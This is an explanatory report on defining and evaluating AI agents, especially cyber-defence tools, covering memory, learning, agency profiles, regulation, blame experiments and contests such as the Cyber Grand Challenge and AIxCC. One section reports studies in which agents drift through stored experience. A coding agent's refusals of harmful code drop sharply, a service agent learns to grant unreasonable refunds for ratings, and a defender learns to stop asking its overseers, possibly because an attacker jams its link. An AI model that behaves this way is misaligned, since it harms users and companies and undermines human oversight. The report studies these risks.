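Vendors may therefore use "memory" to mean different things. One product may search the vendor's library of malware reports, which is knowledge, while another searches its own past incidents, which is memory. To check, an evaluator can copy the installed system, erase one store at a time, and repeat a task that depends on earlier work. If erasing a store doesn't change how the system performs the task, that store is an archive rather than a memory.

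*MemGUI-Bench* (2026) tested an agent that operates a phone on 40 tasks, with and without the tips and shortcuts it had saved from earlier sessions. It completed 45 per cent of the tasks within three attempts with them and 25 per cent without them. The agent could still work using only short-term memory, which suggests that long-term memory improved its performance but was not necessary for it to be an agent.

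The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) concludes that whether an agent has a memory often matters more than which language model it uses. It reports that completion of linked tasks in a benchmark called MemoryArena fell from over 80 per cent to about 45 per cent when a long context replaced an active memory. This result is hard to reconcile with *MemoryArena* (2026) itself, which concludes that agents with nearly perfect scores on older memory tests do poorly when later tasks depend on earlier sessions. The older tests mostly check whether an agent can recall a fact, but a defender also has to recognise that a fact from last week matters to its current decision.

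Long tasks make this harder because text drops out of the context window as the work goes on. *Who Schedules Agent Memory?* (2026) points out that the lost text includes earlier constraints, user preferences and the history of tool use. An agent told at nine in the morning never to restart the payroll server may no longer have that instruction in its context by noon. In the paper's experiments, removing either of the memory's two layers made the agent process more text to store and retrieve information.

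How an agent uses its records also matters. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) added a second agent that kept notes on a task and decided when to remind the first agent of something. This improved results in all three areas tested, most in airline customer service. When the second agent gave advice without keeping notes, results in the airline tasks were worse than with no second agent. Showing the first agent every note at every step sometimes worked about as well as selective reminders, but less consistently.

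The kind of record can also matter. *HiMem* (2026) found that removing detailed records of past conversations hurt performance more than removing the short notes summarizing them, especially on questions about the order of events. Someone investigating a break-in also needs detailed records, because a summary such as "suspicious logins last week" leaves out which login came first.

More memory isn't always better. In *MeClear*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026) looked for stored memories that made an agent's answers worse and hid them during the current task without deleting them. This restored performance in 82.3 per cent of cases. If a product improves when an evaluator erases its store, the product was using that memory, but the memory was harming its performance.

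### What an agent should be allowed to learn

An agent can also learn the wrong lesson from accurate memories. For example, Kott and colleagues see a danger in Blue-17 learning to stop asking its silent command centre for instructions.

The simple method of learning from episodes could easily produce this result. Suppose, using invented scores, that Blue-17 scores 0.5 when it asks, waits ten seconds and then isolates the malware, because the malware spreads during the wait, and 0.8 when it isolates the malware at once. The agent will choose to isolate at once. That conclusion is correct for a network on which the enemy is jamming messages, but people want the agent to ask so that they can stop it when it is wrong, and its record contains no case in which they did. An attacker could even teach it to stop asking by jamming the link during a series of minor attacks before launching a serious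 one.

Language-model agents have shown a similar problem in experiments. In *Your Agent May Misevolve* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2025), a coding agent built up advice for itself from three rounds of ordinary programming tasks. It then refused 54.4 per cent of requests for harmful code, down from 99.4 per cent, although nobody had changed the model's weights.

Shao and colleagues also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds. It behaved steadily until round 60, when its safety collapsed. A few rounds earlier, it had granted an unreasonable refund, received a high rating and concluded that refunds earn high ratings. In 40 further cases, the researchers wrote the past experiences themselves and gave them to seven models. Leading models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, repeated what had scored well before, against the interests of the user or the company, in more than 60 per cent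 of cases. None did so without the memories. The researchers designed these histories to mislead, so the figure doesn't show how often this happens in normal use. Newer models may also do better.

Telling the agents to treat memories as references, not rules, helped only partly. The coding agent's refusal rate rose from 54.4 to 66.9 per cent, still far below the original rate. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) tests for the same drift, which it traces to agents storing runs that received good feedback and using them to guide later decisions. Blue-17 uses its scored episodes in the same way.

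Kott and colleagues describe three options for learning in the field. The agent can rely entirely on what it learned before deployment. It can keep gathering lessons and report them to people without changing its own behaviour. Or it can learn freely, in which case even its goals and policies may change during a mission. They leave open whether an agent should be able to alter its goals, and how far.

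The second arrangement seems the best starting point for a new product, because staff can review each lesson before it takes effect. If attacks change too fast for that, the owner could let the defender learn what malware looks like and which responses work, but keep its goals, its permissions and its duty to ask in code that it can't edit. Blue-17 could then record that the command centre hadn't answered for an hour, but would still have to send the next request.

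A defender that can use only what it learned before deployment would struggle to meet Guarino's requirement, which includes changing its model of the world over time. It could still be an agent for Franklin and Graesser, and for Kott, who doesn't require learning in every case. It would also be safer for some owners to buy than a defender that keeps learning.

Learning also limits how long an evaluation stays valid. Kott and colleagues point out that training changes what an agent knows, and that people will need new ways to certify it. The same applies to a product that keeps learning after installation. Its evaluator should repeat the tests of its goals, initiative and control on a copy with several months of memories, because a fresh installation won't yet have learned, for example, that people don't respond to it.

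## Turning the findings into a verdict

After the checks, an evaluator has a list of findings. A product might work around failures, choose its own steps and keep useful notes, but wait for a person to start it and need approval before deleting anything. The evaluator can then say whether the product is an agent, say to what degree it is one, or provide a profile with one entry per criterion.

A yes-or-no verdict is necessary when a decision depends on it. A company that requires every agent to have a named owner, for example, must decide whether each product is an agent. But a bare "yes" doesn't show which conditions the product only just met.

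A verdict of degree is better than a yes-or-no verdict for comparing systems. In *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems*, Chan, Salganik and colleagues (2023) describe what makes a system more of an agent instead of giving a yes-or-no definition. In their example, a system that produces a literature review from only a topic has more agency than a search engine, which leaves the user to type the queries, read the papers and write the summary. This is true wherever one draws the line. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, also see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, and speak of a system's "agenticness".

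For Ferreira, a system must have at least some of each of five elements, including standing commitments and feedback, to count as an agent. Above that minimum, its degree of agency depends on how fully each element is present. Ferreira also warns against counting parts, because a product can contain a model, a memory, tools and a planner without using them to organize its behaviour around an aim.

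The safest order for a buyer is to write the profile, state which entries the decision requires and how much of each, and then answer yes or no. If two evaluators disagree, they can then see whether they disagree about the product or the requirements.

### Why a total can mislead

It is tempting to turn a profile into a single number by adding up its entries. The problem is easy to see with the scales in Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, which grade four properties from 0 to 5:

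- autonomy: how far the system can act without outside direction or control
- efficacy: how much it can change its environment, and how much that environment matters to people
- goal complexity: whether it can break a goal into parts, put them in order and balance them
- generality: how many kinds of task it can do

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rated four systems. The table adds an invented fifth, a program that shuts off a waterworks' pumps if it predicts a burst pipe, without asking anyone. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel don't calculate totals, and the last column shows why.

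| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo, which plays the board game Go | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 7 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, without tools | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 10 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 | 13 |
| Waymo's self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 | 14 |
| Pump cut-off (invented) | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 10 |

Two systems with the same total can need quite different precautions. ChatGPT-3.5 and the pump cut-off both total 10, but the chatbot can do harm only through a person who acts on what it writes, while the pump cut-off can leave a town without water before anyone knows.

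Weighting the entries doesn't solve the problem. The pump cut-off leads the chatbot 18 to 14 if autonomy and efficacy count double, but the chatbot leads 16 to 12 if goal complexity and generality count double instead. The levels are also only ranks. Nobody has shown that one step up in autonomy equals one step up in generality, so it isn't clear what the sum of the levels would measure.

A total also lets a high level in one entry make up for a zero in another. A system with levels of 4, 4, 0 and 3, where the 0 is for goal complexity, would score 11, more than ChatGPT-3.5's total. But Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something that pursues no goal is not an agent. Each required entry therefore needs its own threshold.

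Even a single rating can combine separate findings. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel rate a system's efficacy from its impact and its type of environment, so complete control of a simulated world and slight control of physical objects are both rated level 3. They offer these levels as rough guides and say the weightings may need adjusting. An evaluator who uses the scale should record the impact and the environment as well as the level.

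### An unsafe agent is still an agent

Kott also describes a proper agent as safe, trustworthy and robust, which the checks so far don't cover. A safe agent anticipates the side effects of its actions and tries not to harm the systems it defends. A trustworthy agent doesn't deceive its operators or friendly agents. A robust agent can defend itself and recover from damage caused by an attack.

These are conditions for being a good agent. For example, a defender that deletes healthy files while hunting for malware is unsafe, but we can still predict much of what it will do from its goal, including that it will try another method if the first one fails. If it stopped responding to whether its actions worked, we could no longer predict it this way, and there would be much less reason to call it an agent.

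If a law made safety part of the definition of an agent and then set rules for agents, the most dangerous products would escape those rules. Published lists of agents don't make this mistake. *The AI Agent Index* (2025) found that developers had disclosed a formal safety policy for only 19.4 per cent of its entries and reported an outside safety evaluation for fewer than 10 per cent. The other developers may have done safety work without publishing it, but the figures show that a product can be listed as an agent without any public evidence of safety.

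The other items on Kott's list need sorting too. For most purposes, a workable minimum has three conditions:

1. The software perceives and acts on something outside itself over the chosen time span.
2. Its behaviour depends on whether its actions bring its goal closer.
3. It chooses at least some of those actions itself.

Initiative, memory, learning and constraints then go into the profile as matters of degree. So does the assigned mission, because it shows whom the agent works for. Ferreira treats the mission similarly. An agent is "delegated" if somebody holds a mandate over it, meaning an authorization they can revoke, and "autonomous" if nobody does, but it is an agent either way.

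In extreme cases, poor robustness can keep software from meeting the minimum. For example, a defender that any malware can switch off within a second may not run long enough to meet the first condition. Safety can also conflict with other entries, since requiring approval for every deletion makes a defender safer but less autonomous. A high level of autonomy is therefore not a mark of quality. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel consider their highest level, at which a system does everything without oversight, undesirable unless the system is well aligned, its abilities are limited and its effects are completely contained.

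### Five profiles and what they keep of Kott's list

People have designed profiles for different jobs, and this explains much of the variation in what they include.

Chan and colleagues wanted to anticipate harm from systems that their developers don't fully control, so they ask to what extent a system can reach a goal without being told how (underspecification), how directly it affects the world, how strongly it acts as if pursuing a measurable objective, and whether it plans over a long period. They regard many factory robots as autonomous but without agency, because the robots work only inside the factory and affect only the product they are making. A better reason seems to be that the robots are told how to reach their goal, since a welding robot affects its product very directly but follows steps somebody else laid down.

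*The AI Agent Index* included a system only if it showed a combination of these four characteristics "to some significant degree". This yes-or-no test has no exact cut-off, so two people could apply it to the same product and disagree.

Shavit and colleagues, writing for OpenAI, wanted to assign safety duties to the companies and people who build and use agents. They ask how complex a system's goals and environment are, how well it adapts to the unexpected, and how reliably it works with little supervision. For example, a program that plays every board game expertly handles a more complex environment than one that plays only chess. They generally assume that people set the goals, and they distinguish agenticness from self-motivation, so their criteria don't include whether a system starts activity on its own.

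Kasirzadeh and Gabriel designed their scales to help regulators match safeguards to systems, but the efficacy scale has a gap for software. It covers simulated environments, physical ones, and "mediated" ones, in which the system affects the world only through people. A program that transfers money between bank accounts fits none of these, because it handles no physical objects and needs no person to carry out its decision. Many security products don't fit either, so an evaluator should write down what the product can change instead of relying on its efficacy level.

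Foster wants a new basic concept for computer science and names four properties of agents: they persist, act autonomously, pursue goals and work in open environments, where they have to interpret things that no designer fully modelled. Foster also orders software from fixed procedures, through adjustable policies and planners, to systems that generate new courses of action as they run, and calls only the last kind agents. Remote Agent, a spacecraft program that made its own plans about 25 years ago, does not qualify because engineers had to give it an explicit model of its actions and their effects. Foster leaves authority out of the definition because an agent may be able to delete a database without being authorized to.

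Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, wanted to know why ordinary tests work badly on agents. They reviewed 240 documented testing practices and identified seven properties that undermine the assumptions behind them:

- memory that lasts between sessions and operators
- priorities that shift with the situation
- a growing set of tools and data sources
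- actions that nobody could list in advance
- choosing which information to look for
- variation that builds up from step to step
- handing work to other agents

The sixth is easy to underestimate. Suppose each step of a task has an independent 95 per cent chance of turning out the same way when testers repeat it. A repeat of a 20-step task will then match the original at every step only about 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). Real steps aren't independent, because each one starts from the result of the last, so one early difference can change everything that follows. Richard and colleagues mostly reasoned from the properties and the test methods, and nobody has yet checked their conclusions by experiment.

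| Profile | What it keeps from Kott's list | What it leaves out | What it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chan and colleagues | Goals, planning, acting without a person in between | Constraints, initiative, memory, learning | How little the instructions specify |
| Shavit and colleagues | Goals, adapting, working with little supervision | Initiative, memory | Complexity of the environment |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | Autonomy, goals; planning and constraints count towards goal complexity | Separate entries for initiative, memory and learning | Efficacy, generality |
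| Foster | Goals, initiative, autonomy, memory | Assigned mission and constraints | Open environments, actions worked out at run time |
| Richard and colleagues | Memory, some initiative | Fixed goals and constraints | New tools, variation between runs, delegation |

None of the five lists has an entry for whether the agent is safe, trustworthy or robust. They also cover initiative poorly, even though it is often what a buyer most wants to know about. For security software, it makes sense to start from Kott's list and add two entries from the others, one for what the product can change and one for how much its behaviour varies between runs.

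A profile also needs a date. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that new tools or a new deployment can change a system's profile while the model stays the same. Richard and colleagues suggest setting conditions under which test evidence expires and naming someone responsible for the remaining uncertainty. A buyer could decide, for example, that a verdict expires when the vendor changes the model or an administrator adds a tool.

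### Official definitions and a borderline product

A company that has to follow a rule can't choose its own definition of an agent, but official texts don't agree on one. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (Raji and Bashir, 2026), a review of 21 peer-reviewed papers, reports that there was still no clear legal definition of agentic AI at the end of 2025.

A borderline product shows how far the texts differ. Suppose a shop buys a "refund agent" to answer emailed complaints. Ordinary code passes each message to a language model, which sorts it into one of five categories. The code then sends the standard reply for that category. If the category is "damaged goods" and the item cost less than £20, the code also pays a refund. Nobody checks the result, and the program keeps no record that affects later decisions.

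The international standard *Information technology — Artificial intelligence — Artificial intelligence concepts and terminology* (ISO/IEC, 2022) defines an AI agent as an automated entity that "senses and responds to its environment and takes actions to achieve its goals". "Automated" means only that it works without human intervention under specified conditions. The refund program probably qualifies as an agent under this definition, and a thermostat might too.

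The standard defines autonomy much more strictly. An autonomous system can change its goal or its intended area of use without outside intervention, control or oversight. A system that works under such control is "heteronomous". An AI agent therefore doesn't have to be autonomous in this sense, and few buyers would want one that was. A vendor who advertises an "autonomous agent" almost certainly means something weaker. The standard's wording may change, since a draft amendment on generative AI, ISO/IEC's *Information technology* (2025), is due for publication in March 2027.

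The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, defines AI systems but not agents. An AI system operates "with varying levels of autonomy" and infers from its inputs how to produce outputs such as decisions. The Act's introductory text explains autonomy as some independence from human involvement, which is far less than the ISO/IEC standard requires. The refund program is an AI system under the Act, whether or not it is also an agent, because its language model infers the category.

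NIST's 2026 request for information on agent security covers systems that can make persistent changes outside themselves. A refund is such a change, so the program meets that condition no matter how little it decides for itself. The condition is reasonable for security, because an attacker who tricks the model into choosing "damaged goods" gets money.

Singapore has gone furthest in writing guidance specifically for agents. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from its media and technology regulator, IMDA, acknowledges that there is no agreed definition. It describes agents as usually having some independence in planning, deciding and acting over several steps towards a goal the user sets. The refund program makes one decision and plans nothing, so it probably falls outside this description, although the word "usually" makes that arguable.

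| Text | What it asks about | Result for the refund program |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC | Automated sensing and acting towards goals | Probably an AI agent, but not autonomous |
| EU AI Act | Some autonomy, and inference from inputs | An AI system, with no separate category for agents |
| NIST's request | Persistent changes outside the system | Meets the condition |
| IMDA | Planning, deciding and acting over several steps | Probably not an agent |

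Under the three-part minimum, the program is not an agent, because it would keep sending the same replies even if the payment service broke and every refund failed. If the shop let the model look up orders, ask customers for photographs, choose the refund amount and try another payment method when one fails, the program would satisfy Singapore's description and probably the three-part minimum. Its classification under the ISO/IEC standard and the EU Act would stay the same.

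IMDA's framework lists access controls, guardrails, human approval and logging among an agent's usual components. The list is good advice for builders, but evaluators shouldn't use it to test whether software is an agent. Software that keeps no logs can still be an agent, though the lack of logs makes accidents harder to investigate.

### What the label changes

Some critics worry that calling software an agent lets the people behind it avoid responsibility. Chan and colleagues agree that people should remain responsible, but argue that denying the software's agency would make it harder to notice when we are handing over control. They compare developers and users to employers, who can be liable for negligently hiring someone who causes harm.

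Responsibility can still be hard to assign. Shavit and colleagues imagine a user who asks an assistant to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. The assistant buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late for a refund. The developer could have made the model more reliable, the company running the assistant could have required approval for purchases, the user could have kept control of the spending, and the airline could have required a person's consent, so each can blame the others. Shavit and colleagues want at least one person or organization to be accountable for every direct harm that goes uncompensated, whatever the software is called.

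Ordinary people do shift blame to AI when it makes more of the decisions, as Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, found in five experiments. Participants from Britain and the United States read a short story in which an AI system hacked into bank accounts to make money. They then rated, from 0 to 100, how far the AI and its user had each caused the losses and deserved blame. In one experiment, 159 recruits each read one of three versions:

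| Who decided what | Causality: AI | Causality: user | Blame: AI | Blame: user |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| User chose the goal and the hacking | 62.2 | 82.0 | 47.4 | 86.7 |
| User asked for money, AI chose the hacking | 79.5 | 50.9 | 73.7 | 49.7 |
| AI chose both the goal and the hacking | 78.1 | 48.0 | 73.2 | 49.4 |

How far people thought the AI had caused the losses changed greatly when it chose the means, but not significantly more when it also chose the goal. In Castelfranchi's terms, people seem to have responded to executive autonomy and hardly at all to motivational autonomy. However, the user who ordered the hacking was a criminal, while the one who just asked for money was not, so the experiment can't fully separate the effect of the AI's freedom from the effect of the user's innocence.

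Another experiment swapped the roles. When an AI told a person to make money and the person decided to hack banks, participants rated the person's causal role at about 92 and the AI's at about 25. When the person gave the instruction and the AI decided to hack banks, the ratings were 79.5 for the AI and 50.9 for the person. Participants were more willing to excuse an AI that had only given an instruction than a human who had done the same.

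The ratings also depended on how a story described the AI. In one version, a language model planned the hacking and a separate "agentic tool" carried it out. The user had still only asked for money, but the user's causality rating fell from 50.9 in the earlier experiment to 25.0, and the blame rating fell from 49.7 to 28.2. The tool received a higher causality rating (78.4) than the model (68.7). Adding a developer who had skipped the safety tests also reduced the user's ratings but barely affected the AI's. A company could therefore make its staff look less responsible in an incident report by describing its software as several components, even though nobody had acted differently.

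These were ratings of invented stories, not court judgments. Carro and Lagnado also varied what the AI decided and did not compare the labels "agent" and "program" for the same behaviour, so the effect of the label alone remains untested.

Sellers have a more obvious reason to use the label. The research firm Gartner estimated in June 2025 that only about 130 of the thousands of companies selling agentic AI had a genuine product. It accused many others of "agent washing", or renaming chatbots, assistants and scripted automation as agents. Gartner published the estimate without listing the products or tests behind it, so it is weak evidence of how common the practice is.

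Loose labels also make adoption figures hard to interpret. Raji and Bashir quote a KPMG survey in which the share of organizations that had deployed agents rose from 11 per cent in the first quarter of 2025 to 42 per cent in the third. That increase may include organizations that started calling their existing software agents.

A buyer can test the "agent" label by asking the vendor to show one case where the product chose a step nobody had written into its workflow, and one where it changed course because a step had failed. The vendor of the original refund program could show neither. As more laws and company rules apply specifically to agents, some vendors will have the opposite incentive, to call an agent a "workflow" or an "assistant". Buyers can test those labels with the same two requests.

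## Applying the criteria to security tools

Security companies often call a program an "agent" when it is only a sensor. An "endpoint agent" is a program that a company installs on each endpoint (a computer such as a laptop or a server) so that a central system can monitor it. Many endpoint agents do little more than collect log entries and send them on.

Researchers also use the word "agent" loosely. *A Cyber Range Evaluation of Inductive Autonomous Network Incident Response Agents* (Nyberg, Sommestad and colleagues, 2026) describes a test of automated defenders on a network of 37 virtual machines that contained four kinds of "agent". The defender and the program that attacked the network were both called agents. Simulated employees who exchanged emails and opened files were "user agents". Nearly every machine also ran a "Wazuh agent", named after a monitoring product, which reported log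 entries that matched a rule. The Wazuh agent could carry out commands, such as switching off its machine, but the defender, which ran on another computer, decided when.

In *Intelligent Autonomous Agents are Key to Cyber Defense*, Kott (2018) expected commercial endpoint detection and response products to keep relying on a central server or the cloud, which would limit what the program on each machine decides for itself. If so, an evaluator should judge the program and its server separately, because a company may lose access to the server during an attack.

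### Watchers and doers

In the 2023 list of criteria, Kott contrasts AICA with existing tools by calling it "a doer, not merely a watcher", an idea from earlier work with Paul Théron. Kott says most tools monitor traffic, check files and classify what they find, but concedes that they also act by issuing alerts, stopping suspicious connections and quarantining suspected malware. They do little to weigh options, carry out a response in several steps or restore a damaged system, and people have to do that work.

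After this concession, the contrast is between fixed responses and planned ones. A virus scanner that quarantines an essential system file can stop a computer from working, so it is a doer, but it doesn't plan. A program that investigates a break-in may choose every step of its search but change nothing except its report. Even AICA would not always plan. Kott allows it to use simple condition-action rules when it has no time to reason, so its fastest responses might work like those of the tools it is meant to improve on.

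The three minimum conditions are therefore a better test of agency than the distinction between monitoring and taking action. A tool must act on something outside itself, respond to whether its actions work, and choose some of those actions itself.

### Scanners, detectors and playbooks

A signature scanner compares files with a list of patterns taken from known malware and quarantines any that match. The system to judge is the installed program and its list, not the vendor or the owner. Its mission is to keep malware off the machine, but its narrower goal is to quarantine every file that matches the list. The owner can add constraints, such as folders it must not touch.

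The scanner acts without asking anyone, but the vendor's list and the owner's settings determine what it does. Each scan starts on request, on a schedule or when a file is opened. If quarantining a file fails, the scanner reports an error or uses a fallback its developers wrote. It has knowledge but usually no memory that changes its later choices, and any learning happens at the vendor's laboratory. It isn't an agent, because it meets only the first of the three conditions.

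An intrusion detector monitors network traffic or logs for signs of an attack and raises alerts. Its owner usually gives it read-only access, which is a strong constraint. It runs continuously, but each alert is a response to incoming data. Some detectors learn what normal traffic looks like, so they meet a criterion that the scanner fails. Learning changes which events cause an alert, but it doesn't make the detector an agent, because if staff ignore the alert, the detector doesn't look for another way to stop the attack.

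A detector's mistakes affect any tool that acts on its alerts. Nyberg and colleagues ran their detection rules without an attacker and found an average false-alert probability of 1.7 per cent for each type of attack step in each time step. The average was 3.3 per cent with simulated employees at work.

A response playbook turns alerts into actions. The simplest playbook in Du and Kiekintveld's (2026) *FOE-Dreamer* experiment applied a matching defence to any machine on which an alert suggested an attack. A more elaborate one, which they compared with their own defender, set up a decoy server and a decoy file. It isolated any machine where somebody touched a decoy or where an alert suggested that an attacker had gained more privileges, and it restarted an isolated machine once if no more alerts arrived.

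The playbook isn't an agent under the three conditions, although Franklin and Graesser's definition, which includes thermostats, would probably include it. Its rule about restarting looks like goal pursuit because it depends on what happens after the isolation. But if the isolation command stopped working, the playbook would keep trying to isolate the same machine as alerts arrived, because its author didn't give it another way to contain an attack. It has a mission from the security team, permissions that limit it and a little memory for recording which machines it has restarted, but it doesn't learn, and its author chose its actions in advance.

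### A self-spreading worm

A worm's author gives it a mission and may also build in constraints, such as a stop date. Once released, the worm acts without prompting, and often nobody can recall it. A worm would be one of the best examples of an agent if freedom from human control were enough to make software one.

The six traits first appeared in Guarino's paper in NATO CCD COE's *5th International Conference on Cyber Conflict Proceedings* (2013). Guarino described Stuxnet, the worm that sabotaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium plant, as the most advanced cyber weapon then known, but judged that it fell short of being an autonomous agent. Stuxnet had no internal picture of its surroundings, such as a map of the network. It didn't learn, and its programmers had fixed the criteria it used to select targets.

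Guarino also found no continuity over time, but this objection is weaker than the others, because a worm can stay active on a machine for months. A worm that repeats the same steps on every machine, whatever happened on the last one, meets only the first of the three conditions, but one that changed its approach after failing could meet all three. Franklin and Graesser count viruses as agents anyway, because their definition requires neither learning nor a choice of methods.

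### The Cyber Grand Challenge

In August 2016, seven automatic systems competed on a sealed network in the *Cyber Grand Challenge*, organised by DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency. More than 100 teams had entered. Each finalist's system had to find flaws in unfamiliar programs, prove them against its opponents and repair its own copies of the programs, all without human help. The competition's archive records 96 rounds in a little over nine hours, or less than six minutes a round.

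A system called Mayhem won with 270,042 points, ahead of Xandra with 262,036 and Mechanical Phish with 254,452. According to Communications of the ACM, Mayhem beat the last-place system by less than 11 per cent. Mayhem then entered a tournament against the best human hackers and came last of 15.

Mayhem's score is a weaker sign of how active it was than one might expect. The blogger fuzyll (2016) analysed the contest data in *the only winning move* and reported that Mayhem did nothing for about the last 30 rounds because it was receiving data too slowly. It still won, though it was idle for nearly a third of the contest. Availability multiplied the rest of the score, so a team could lose fewer points by leaving a working program alone than by replacing it with a repaired version that ran badly.

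While it was working, such a system met the three conditions. It acted on programs outside itself. It searched for flaws by trying something, seeing whether it worked and using the result to decide what to try next. Nobody told it which flaws to look for or how to repair them. The contest supplied the mission and the constraints, and the system needed a record of what it had found and repaired. It worked without requests from its team, though the contest's rounds set the pace.

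CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, takes a less generous view. Its report on autonomous defence calls the systems "not particularly autonomous" because machine learning was almost absent from the contest and people had prescribed most of the techniques. The systems therefore had little autonomy from their designers, which is Russell and Norvig's sense of the term, but they had a great deal of autonomy from their users, who could only watch.

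### Defenders trained by reinforcement learning

CSET wrote the report with the Alan Turing Institute in Britain in 2023. It covers defenders that learn from rewards in a simulator, and concludes that no autonomous cyber defence system was in operation yet and that the first was still years away.

The defenders of the time were small. In the second CAGE challenge, a competition for such defenders, the simulated network had 13 computers. A defender received 62 observations and could take 158 actions, such as cleaning a computer or setting up a decoy. The winner considered only 36 of these actions. Its neural networks had 20,938 adjustable numbers, compared with 8.2 million in AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players. *Towards Production-Worthy Simulation for Autonomous Cyber Operations* (2025) reports that defenders trained in that simulator still weren't in use on real networks,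 mostly because real attackers and defenders aren't limited to a short list of actions.

Nyberg and colleagues came closer to real conditions by training two defenders in a simulator and then running them on the 37 virtual machines, where an automated attacker had two hours to take over as many as it could. Every 30 seconds, the experiment's software collected new alerts, and if anything had changed, the defender chose to wait, switch off a machine or block its traffic with other parts of the network.

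The defender had to balance security against disruption. Each machine had ratings from 1 to 5 for confidentiality, integrity and availability. In every time step, each machine under the attacker's control added the sum of its confidentiality and integrity ratings to the defender's penalty, and each machine that the defender had switched off added its availability rating. Switching off a machine with an availability rating of 4 to save another whose confidentiality and integrity ratings add up to 3 would therefore bring a larger penalty than the attack would have.

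The table shows the average total cost with simulated employees on the network. The focused attacker took a direct route to a payroll machine, and the exploring attacker chose its targets more randomly.

| Who defended | Cost against the focused attacker | Cost against the exploring attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 2,883 | 10,875 |
| People | 2,956 | 2,875 |
| Defender trained with false alerts | 5,812 | 8,597 |
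| Simple playbook | 9,525 | 12,157 |
| Defender trained without false alerts | 13,205 | 14,270 |

Against the focused attacker, doing nothing beat every automated defender and was about as good as having a person in charge. Against the exploring attacker, only one trained defender did better than doing nothing, and people did far better than both trained defenders. Only five people took part, so their exact averages mean little, but the gap is large. The main difference between the two trained defenders was that one was trained with false alerts. It learned to wait 94 per cent of the time, compared with 85 per cent for the other, which did worse than the simple playbook in every condition.

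It is harder to say whether these defenders pursued their goal. When a defender sent a command to switch off a machine, the software recorded the command and removed the machine from the defender's database. If the command got lost on the way, the defender had no direct way to know. If the machine then caused another alert, it reappeared in the database for a single step, which gave the defender only a little feedback and one more chance to act.

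Whether these tools have a memory depends on whether the database counts as part of the tool. The trained policy has no memory, and the same database contents always lead to the same action. But the database keeps a history of alerts and actions, so the policy and database together have one. CSET had warned that a capable defender "cannot be an amnesiac" and described this arrangement as one solution.

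Du and Kiekintveld built a defender with a memory and a world model. One part of the model predicts what the defender's actions will change, and another predicts the ordinary activity of users. A separate component uses recent observations to predict what the attacker will do next. The defender improves mostly by practising on predicted futures, so it needs less time on the network. It trained for three days on eight copies of an eight-machine network. Every five seconds, it checked the network's state and chose to isolate a machine, restart it, monitor it more closely, set a trap or wait.

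Du and Kiekintveld measured the loss over episodes of about eight minutes, counting both successful attacks and disruption to users. Against a cautious attacker that withdrew at the first sign of a trap, their defender lost 48 points. Two standard learning methods lost 102 and 118, the elaborate playbook lost 138, and doing nothing lost 178. Against a bolder attacker, their defender lost 38 and the playbook 88. When they merged the two parts of the world model, the loss against the cautious attacker rose from 48 to 62, and to 78 when they also removed the component that predicted the attacker.

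These figures can't be compared with the much worse ones from the larger network, because the two experiments penalized attacks and disruption differently. The network that Du and Kiekintveld call "operational" is a test network running real software, with scripted users and attackers. During training, it also gave the system a record of what the attacker had actually done. A company couldn't simply repeat the training on its own network, because a real attacker wouldn't supply that record.

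Both designs define the mission as a reward and the constraints as a short list of available actions, with penalties for disruption. The defenders monitor their networks under a standing goal, and nobody approves their choices. Du and Kiekintveld's defender is an agent on its test network because it observes which machines are up and which traps have gone off, keeps track of what it has tried, and can change its approach. The defenders on the larger network are borderline because they get little information about whether their commands worked.

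### Language-model systems that find and patch flaws

DARPA returned to automatic repair with the AI Cyber Challenge, whose final took place in 2025. *SoK* (Zhang, Park and colleagues, 2026) studies the seven finalists' code and the contest records. The systems spent about 143 hours examining 53 challenges based on real open-source software, most with flaws that the organisers had planted. Each team had 85,000 dollars for cloud computing and 50,000 dollars for language models. Trail of Bits (2025), whose system came second, notes that the rules prohibited human interaction.

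DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws (86 per cent) and repaired 43 (68 per cent). Some sources still give lower percentages because DARPA first put the number of planted flaws at 70. The systems also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and supplied 11 patches for real flaws. They submitted a patch in 45 minutes on average, and each successful task cost about 152 dollars. Language models accounted for only 82,000 of the 359,000 dollars spent, according to DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation*.

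These systems clearly meet the condition that behaviour depends on results. A typical one looks for an input that makes a program crash. It then prompts a language model for a repair, rebuilds the program, tries the same input again and usually runs the project's own tests. If the program still crashes or a test fails, the system sends the error to the model, which generates a different repair. The system decides where to look, which methods to use and when a patch is good enough to submit.

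The teams left different amounts of the work to language models. Trail of Bits' system, Buttercup, followed fixed workflows and used language models only where ordinary tools weren't enough. RoboDuck, from the security company Theori, let language models direct as much of the work as possible. Buttercup still tried new repairs when earlier ones failed, although someone who judged only its fixed workflows might call it a playbook.

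The systems showed less initiative, because the organisers decided when there was something to examine. Each task began with a new release of a project or a change to its code. The budget was a fixed limit, while inaccurate submissions drew mild penalties. A team whose submissions were right only half the time lost 6 per cent of its score on that challenge. Without its accuracy penalties, RoboDuck would have finished second instead of third.

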